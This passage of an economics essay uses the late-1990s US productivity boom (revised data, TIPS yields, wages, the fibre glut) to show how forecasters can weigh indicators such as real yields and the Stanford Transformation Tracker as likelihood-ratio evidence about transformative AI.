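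*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) estimates how much unmeasured investment of this kind accompanied research, software and computer hardware in the US. After adjusting for this investment, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap means that official figures were still understating growth two decades after the surge began.

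However, these estimates can't explain much of the slowdown, most of which seems to have been real. Between 2004 and 2017 the gap grew by about 0.3 percentage points a year, while growth in output per hour had fallen by about 1.5 points.

Errors in the early data also made productivity growth look slower than it was. In September 1996, official figures showed that productivity had grown by 0.89% a year between 1989 and 1995. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) reports that by February 2000 the figure for the same years had risen to 1.40%, partly because statisticians had started to count software as investment, and it is now 1.51%.

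The first estimates could even get the direction wrong. They showed yearly productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later. In the revised data, it rose from 1.6% to 2.5% over the same period, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). Anyone relying on the official figures in late 1996 would have concluded that computers were failing to raise productivity growth, just as their effect was becoming large.

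The same could happen with AI. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the San Francisco Fed think the US may be in the early stages of a productivity boom that will become clear only in retrospect. They found that executives perceived larger gains from AI than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. But the figures would also be weak if AI were doing little, so the J-curve is a reason to give early productivity data less weight, not to expect a boom.

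### How long forecasters took to notice

Williams, president of the New York Fed, says professional forecasters fully recognised the surge only several years after it had started. The Congressional Budget Office says its five-year forecasts from 1992 to 1996 underestimated GDP growth by an average of more than one percentage point a year. Private forecasters treated most of the good news from 1996 to 1999 as temporary, then became much more optimistic around 2000, just before a recession.

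This slowness was reasonable, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. Williams finds that a simple statistical rule, which moves the estimate of the trend part of the way towards each new figure, tracks the forecasts well. Suppose forecasters correct 10% of their error each year (an illustrative figure), and true growth rises from 1.5% to 3%. After five years they expect 2.1%, and after ten they expect 2.5%. Their forecasts keep rising for as long as the boom lasts, so they are most optimistic when it ends, which in this case was after about ten years. In early 2006, when growth had already begun to slow, forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2006) expected productivity to grow by 2.44% a year over the next decade.

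Slow recognition of faster growth can also delay the rise in interest rates. Williams describes simulations in the New York Fed's model of the US economy. If everyone recognises faster growth at once, real interest rates jump as soon as it begins. If people learn gradually from the data, they at first treat the improvement as a one-off, so rates rise later and lag growth. He adds that rates rise earlier if firms must buy new equipment to use the technology, as they did with computers.

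According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee made a similar distinction in May 2026 between 1995, when the boom was a surprise, and 1999, when people expected it to continue. In a model the Chicago Fed later published, productivity growth raises the neutral rate only if people anticipate it, because people don't spend future income they don't expect.

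### Real yields in the US and Britain

The US Treasury first sold TIPS in January 1997, about two years after the surge began, so there is no direct record of whether American real yields rose beforehand. MNI's *US Data* lists the yield at every auction of ten-year TIPS from then until 2018. The table compares some of these yields with the Federal Reserve's target for short-term interest rates at the time.

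| Auction | Ten-year TIPS yield | Fed's target rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 3.45% | 5.25% |
| January 1998 | 3.73% | 5.5% |
| January 1999 | 3.90% | 4.75% |
| January 2000 | 4.34% | 5.5% |
| January 2001 | 3.52% | 6% |
| July 2003 | 2.00% | 1% |

The yield rose by 0.9 percentage points in three years and then fell by 2.3 points in three and a half. The fall is harder to reconcile with the interest-rate argument than the rise, because productivity was still growing quickly at the time. *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the US government's budget from early 2005, describes productivity growth after 2000 as the fastest in over fifty years. Forecasters also remained optimistic about the next decade. If expected growth had been the main influence on real yields, they should have stayed high until at least 2005.

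British yields fell during the boom, while American yields rose. Long-dated British inflation-linked bonds yielded 3.58% at the end of 1996, according to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1997). By April 2000 the ten-year yield was only about 2%, half the American level, according to Brooke, Clare and Lekkos's *A comparison of long bond yields*. Money could move freely between the two countries, so if investors everywhere had expected computers to make the world much richer, both yields should have risen.

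Britain's yields probably fell for local reasons. Brooke and colleagues found that the government was issuing fewer bonds while institutions wanted more of them. The pensions magazine IPE reported that many people blamed the Minimum Funding Requirement, a rule introduced under the Pensions Act of 1995, for pension funds' rush into government bonds. A pension rule and a budget surplus may have moved Britain's real yields more than the computer boom moved those in the US.

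American yields were also distorted, because TIPS were new and investors wanted extra yield for holding an unfamiliar bond that was hard to sell quickly. *Understanding Inflation-Indexed Bond Markets* (Campbell, Shiller and Viceira, 2009) estimated what ten-year TIPS would have yielded if they had reflected only expected short-term real rates. This hypothetical yield averaged 1.0% up to 2008, while the actual yield averaged 2.7%. The gap was large at first and shrank fairly steadily until 2008, so a good part of the 4.3% yield in 2000 was probably a premium. The shrinking premium helps explain why yields fell so far after 2000, but it can't explain why they rose between 1997 and 2000.

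### Expected growth, investment and the Fed

The Fed's decisions don't explain the rise in the TIPS yield well. In late 1998 the Fed cut its target rate by 0.75 points after a financial crisis that began in Russia, yet the yield was higher in January 1999 than a year earlier. The yield also fell during 2000, even though the Fed's rate rose. Both rose in 1997 and 1999, but between January 1997 and January 2000 the Fed's rate rose by only 0.25 points, compared with 0.9 for the yield. Investors anticipate the Fed's decisions, so long yields don't have to rise on the same day as the target, but the two are still far from closely matched. The Fed matters more after 2000, when it cut its rate from 6.5% to 1%.

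Faster expected growth and heavy investment are both better candidates, and they are hard to separate. Al Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, used both in one argument for higher real rates at a Fed meeting in May 1997. He said that households expecting higher incomes would borrow to spend early, which is also the reason Chow and colleagues give in the case of AI, and that firms expecting higher profits would borrow to invest.

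A year later, Broaddus compared yields on bonds of different maturities. He expected the return on new equipment to fall as firms installed more of it, so short-term real rates should have been higher than long-term ones. They were about the same, and he suspected that the Fed was holding short-term rates too low. Investors may instead have thought that high returns would last. The U.S. Treasury's *Record Setting Auction Data* lists a yield of 4.14% for 30-year TIPS in October 1999, close to what ten-year TIPS paid that year. If investors had expected only a brief shortage of funds for investment, the 30-year yield should have been well below the ten-year yield. But the two yields could also have been close because investors wanted a larger premium on the longer bond.

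With γ = 1, the 0.9-point rise would match a 0.9-point increase in expected yearly growth, which is about what an optimist in 1999 might have believed. The evidence is therefore consistent with bond investors noticing the boom, though they noticed it while it was happening. Stock investors noticed it too, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index more than tripled over the same three years.

Ten-year real yields have risen about 1.1 points since February 2026, slightly more than they did in those three years. Halperin said a one-point rise would surprise him, but yields rose almost that much during a boom that raised productivity growth by 1.5 points, far less than 28.

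### How well high yields predicted growth

US GDP grew by a little under 2% a year in the decade after January 2000, roughly half its pace in the 1990s. A column in IndustryWeek's *The Economy*, written around the turn of the century, had forecast average growth of 4% for the next ten years. By July 2003 the TIPS yield had fallen to less than half its January 2000 peak, but growth over the following decade was also a little under 2%.

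Bond investors were partly right, since productivity kept growing quickly for about half of the first decade. But two recessions, the second after a financial crisis, left many people out of work. Investors in 2000 could hardly have foreseen a collapse in the mortgage market. This is a general weakness of long-term yields as forecasts, because they depend on everything that might happen to consumption, and the technology is only one part of that.

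Term premiums also make it harder to infer growth expectations from long-term real yields. In *Understanding the real rate conundrum*, Joyce and Kaminska found that lower term premiums explained more of the later fall in British long-term real rates than lower expected short-term rates did. They suggest that strong demand for the bonds from institutions and foreign central banks pushed the premiums down. Someone who took falling real yields in the 2000s as a forecast of slower growth would have been right largely by luck.

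### Wages and the labour share

Wages and prices together gave an earlier sign of the productivity surge than official productivity figures did. In September 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, told colleagues that wage increases were "very clearly accelerating" while prices were not. Firms that pay more without charging more must either accept lower profits or produce more per hour. Since profits were healthy, he concluded that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed, and later revisions supported him. Rising wages alone could have simply meant that workers were scarce.

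Greenspan also thought that new technology was holding wages down, because workers who feared losing their jobs to automation asked for less. If so, fear of automation had the opposite effect from what Cavounidis and colleagues found among wagon drivers. The difference could be that young people can avoid a trade before they enter it, while people already in it can only ask for less to keep their jobs. But Greenspan's explanation was an interpretation, and low inflation in those years had other possible causes.

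The typical American's real hourly pay had barely risen since the early 1970s. It began to grow at a little over 1% a year around 1996 and stalled again after about 2002. For most workers, real pay rose with the surge and stopped growing slightly before the surge ended.

As with electricity, relative pay changed much sooner than average pay. The pay gap between university graduates and people who had only finished high school widened fastest in the 1980s, when Solow could find no sign of computers in the productivity figures. Many economists think computers contributed by making graduates' work more valuable and replacing some routine office and factory jobs, though the number of graduates was also growing more slowly. The gap widened much less after 2000, and graduates' real pay rose little in the 2000s, except among those with postgraduate degrees.

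The labour share moved last. It rose slightly during the late 1990s, and its level in 2000 did not predict the fall over the next ten years. In official US figures, workers received roughly 63% of business income in 2000 and about 57% by the early 2010s. Economists disagree about how much of that fall technology caused, because competition from Chinese imports and the growth of very large companies happened at the same time.

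PIMCO argues that AI may not repeat the wage gains of the 1990s. It says the technology of that decade mostly made workers more productive, and it takes share prices as a sign that AI's gains will go to fewer people. The late 1990s would then be a poor precedent for wages, even if AI raised productivity by as much.

### The fibre that nobody used

Telecoms companies expected internet traffic to keep growing explosively, so they dug up streets to lay optical fibre. In the two years to mid-2001 they laid 100 million miles of it around the world and spent $35 billion, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, though Merrill Lynch estimated just under 9%.

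These figures exaggerate the waste. A cable contains many strands of fibre, and digging the trench costs far more than adding strands, so a sensible company lays extra ones for later. If it lays 100 and lights five, 95% of its fibre is "dark", even if it meets all its customers' needs and would have saved no money by waiting. Some analysts told the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) that the fair measure was use of the major routes, and one of them thought those routes had too little working capacity. The shortage was often in the last stretch to the customer. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) describes a hair salon that still had no fibre connection, although its street had been dug up 28 times since 1990.

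Investors nevertheless lost a lot of money. By 2002 more than 60 telecoms companies had gone bankrupt, and companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the next decade, according to Communications of the ACM. Installation in the United States did not get close to its earlier level again until 2011. The bust had begun by 2001, yet the next three years were among the best for productivity.

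The glut helped later internet companies to some extent, as the usual account holds, by letting them buy capacity for less than it had cost to build. But much of the fibre may never have carried any traffic. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had the impression that companies left much of it unused because better fibre came on the market. They reused some of the empty conduits, the pipes that protect the cables, for newer fibre. Odlyzko stressed that he lacked solid data.

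If AI companies overbuild, their buildings, grid connections and power stations will last for decades, like the conduits from the telecoms boom. Chips correspond to the fibre but age faster. Most of the money in a data centre goes on chips, so later users might inherit a smaller share of what investors paid for than they did after the telecoms boom.

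## How much a change in an indicator should alter a forecast

Ten-year real yields in the US have risen slightly more in 2026 than they did during the computer boom of the late 1990s, and economic growth after that boom stayed far below 30%. How much the 2026 rise should change a forecast of transformative AI depends on how much more likely such a rise is if transformation is near than if it isn't.

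### Likelihood ratios

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the change if transformation is near ÷ chance of the change if it isn't

"Near" needs a date, such as within 15 years, or nobody can estimate either chance.

To use the ratio, a forecaster converts their earlier probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose they start at 20%. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If yields rise and the ratio is 2, the odds become 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 33%. A ratio of 10 would raise the probability to about 71%, and a ratio of 1 would leave it at 20%.

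A surprising change in an indicator can still have a low likelihood ratio. If yields have a 5% chance of rising by a percentage point when transformative AI isn't near and a 10% chance when it is, the rise would be surprising in either case, but the likelihood ratio is only 2.

### When deficits can cause the same rise

Here is an example with invented numbers. If transformation is near, there is a 30% chance that investors notice this year and push real yields up by a percentage point. Other causes, such as government deficits, independently have a 40% chance of producing the same rise, whether or not transformation is near. The probability of the rise is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% if transformation is near and 40% if it isn't. Seeing the rise should therefore multiply the odds that transformation is near by 58 ÷ 40 = 1.45.

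| Chance that other causes raise yields | Likelihood ratio of a rise | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 63% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 48% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 35% |
| 40% | 1.45 | 27% |

If yields *don't* rise, the ratio is 0.7 in every row, and the forecast drops from 20% to 15%. The other causes must have been absent in either case, so they cancel out. In this example, flat yields are just as informative in a year of heavy government borrowing as in a quiet one, while a rise is much less so. (A recession could hide a rise by pushing yields down, which would bring the 0.7 closer to 1.)

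The rise in 2026 belongs near the bottom of the table, since companies and governments were borrowing heavily and central banks were raising rates. The 30% is a guess. If bond investors are slow to understand AI, it could be 5%, and then even a rise in a year without those other causes should change the forecast little.

### An unmoved wage

If AI were going to transform the economy in 2036, wages in 2026 would probably still look normal, because employers pay for present work. Wages would probably also look normal if AI were never going to transform the economy. Suppose the chance of normal wages is 95% in the first case and 97% in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98, so observing normal wages lowers a 20% forecast of transformation to 19.7%.

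Normal wages are stronger evidence about shorter horizons. For example, they are good evidence against the claim that machines can already do most jobs cheaply. The fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs probably has a likelihood ratio above 1, but AI that replaced some entry-level work and then stopped improving would cause the same fall.

### Can a forecaster set a threshold in advance?

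Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that a further one-point rise in real rates would surprise him, but he didn't say how much it would change his forecast. When Benzell asked whether such a rise would double his odds of transformative AI within five years, Halperin gave his general forecast instead: a 10% or 15% chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030, and a 50% to 80% chance of it happening between 2035 and 2050. If a one-point rise did double his odds, a 12.5% chance, the midpoint of his pre-2030 figures, would become about 22%.

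Whether yields have risen enough to surprise Halperin depends on the bond's maturity. The ten-year real yield has risen 1.1 percentage points since February, but the 30-year yield, which Benzell asked about, has risen only about half a point. Halperin said he would want to look at several maturities together, and he set no time limit.

A useful threshold for interest rates would specify the bond, the period and how to account for other causes, such as government deficits. The forecaster should also write down in advance the likelihood ratio they will apply. Otherwise, people can blame deficits or ignore them depending on whether they like the result.

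Choosing that ratio is the hard part. History helps us estimate the chance of a rise in yields when no transformation is near. In 2022, for example, the ten-year real yield rose by more than two and a half percentage points between March and December, mostly before ChatGPT was released, so a one-point rise within a year can't be very rare. But no economy has been through an AI transformation, so the chance of a rise when one is near has to come from theory, and economists' models differ even on whether yields would rise or fall.

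A higher threshold would be more reliable but would give less warning. Halperin thought growth would be "going bananas" if the risk-free real rate went above 10%. Deficits and wars have not pushed US long-term real rates close to that level in recent decades, so the likelihood ratio would be very large. By then, however, most people would probably have noticed the growth from other evidence.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

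The economist William Nordhaus tried to set out in advance the tests for an economic singularity, which he defined as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate rapidly. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he concluded that the singularity was not near.

His argument depends on how easily computers can replace everything else that production needs. In simplified form, his growth equation is:

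growth of output = capital share × (technical progress + growth of capital) + (1 − capital share) × growth of labour

If computers are a poor substitute for workers, capital's share of income falls as computers improve, and slow-growing labour limits economic growth. If they are a good substitute, the share rises towards 100%. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, which the economy can produce, so more output allows more capital, which raises output further.

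In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus simulated an economy with technical progress of 10% a year, a constant number of workers and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25 (above 1, the two are good substitutes). Growth stayed unremarkable for decades, then rose sharply after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passed 80%.

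The draft applied six tests to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital is a good substitute for labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
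| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth outside the technology industry | No |

The dates come from extending past trends in a straight line, such as the rise in capital's share of about half a percentage point a year since 2000. This method can't predict a sudden improvement in AI, which is what people who expect a singularity have in mind. Even if transformation were going to arrive in 2040, most of these tests would probably still have failed in 2015, so the failures had a likelihood ratio not far below 1 for that forecast. They were better evidence that a singularity had not already begun.

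Readers of the same results also made different forecasts. In an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter used economic arguments like these to put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at somewhat under 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. Another thought Nordhaus would probably put it at 10% or less.

Nordhaus's model also shows how hard it is to know which way an indicator should move. In his simulation, wages rise ever faster, by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. His equations seem to imply that real interest rates would rise as growth accelerated, because an extra unit of capital produces more and more as technology improves, but he wrote in the draft that they would fall to zero.

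### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab started its Transformation Tracker with three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital). It dropped his test of the capital-to-output ratio because that ratio might rise and then fall. It added other indicators, including real interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

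For each indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019 and measures how long departures from the trend tend to last. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, centred on the trend's value in 2010, and compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated averages. An indicator at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, one at or above the 95th as strong evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence.

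| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild (4) | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, both for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry |

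Capital's share along the supply chain is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no human work.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported two strong, three mild and seven neutral ratings for May. The July update had one more mild rating, but it came before much of the year's rise in real yields. The tracker also responds slowly because it averages yields over a year. If yields jumped by one percentage point and stayed there, the average would have risen by only half a point after six months.

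### How many indicators should pass by chance

If every indicator had stayed around its 2010 level and the simulations were accurate, each would have a 20% chance of reaching the lower threshold. On average, 2.4 of the 12 indicators (12 × 0.2) would earn a mild or strong rating by chance, but six did. If the indicators were independent, the chance of six or more doing so would be only about 2%.

But the indicators aren't independent. A data-centre boom needs equipment, software, electricity and borrowed money, so it could have contributed to all four mild ratings. Correlation doesn't change the average of 2.4, but it makes high counts more common. If the 12 indicators formed four independent groups of three, and the indicators in each group always moved together, six or more would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

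Counting related ratings as independent evidence can distort a forecast. Suppose four mild ratings each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 5, which would raise a 20% forecast to 56%. If all four ratings reflect a single construction boom, the forecaster should apply the ratio only once, which raises the forecast to 27%.

An indicator can also earn a strong rating by continuing an old trend. Suppose capital's share rises by 0.2 points a year throughout, so that by 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level. If the 95th percentile is 2.5 points above the 2010 level, the share earns a strong rating even though its trend never changed. The lab counts such trends on purpose, because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence. But it describes both of its strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend, so neither rating is a sign that AI has changed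 anything recently. Of the other ten indicators, four passed, and luck would produce at least that many passes 12% of the time even if the indicators were independent.

The 95th percentile means that a reading this high had a 5% chance if nothing had changed. A likelihood ratio also requires the chance of such a reading if transformation were ten years away. If that chance is also 5%, the ratio is 1, and the reading gives no reason to change the forecast.

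The neutral ratings have similar limits. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading ones, so normal output growth mainly shows that transformation hasn't started. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise found limited signs of broad transformation in output and labour-market data, with real effects concentrated in certain parts of the economy. Even if productivity growth passed a threshold, AI might not be the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

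### Delays and revisions in the data

An indicator that moves six months before an event gives no warning if statisticians take nine months to publish it. Bond yields are available every trading day and nobody revises them. The US government publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, then revises it for years. It estimates the stock of business equipment and software only once a year, so a tracker updated monthly can still rely on old figures for several indicators.

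A forecaster who trusted the first productivity figures in 1996 would have changed their forecast in the wrong direction. Forecasters should therefore give a first estimate a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than they would give the same figure after revision.

Private data can be faster than official data but narrower. ADP's payroll records let the Stanford lab follow more than 730 occupations every month, whereas the official count based on tax records is quarterly. But the lab's sample of 25,000 firms doesn't represent the whole US labour market.

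| Indicator | When it should move | Main other causes | How quickly it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for turbines and transformers | Years before new capacity opens | Other demand for electricity, speculative orders | Quarterly, from company reports |
| Long-term real yields | When investors change their expectations | Deficits, central banks, war, demand for safe assets | Daily, never revised |
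| AI capital spending | While companies build | Excessive optimism, higher equipment prices | Quarterly, within weeks |
| Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | When firms start to use AI, or slightly earlier | Interest rates, earlier overhiring | Monthly, from payroll firms |
| Average real wages | After AI can do the work, possibly up before down | Labour shortages, immigration, inflation | Monthly, with revisions |
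| Capital's share of income | As automation spreads | Trade, market power, housing, measurement errors | Quarterly, revised for years |
| Productivity growth | Once many firms use AI well | Business cycles, unmeasured investment | Quarterly, revised for years |
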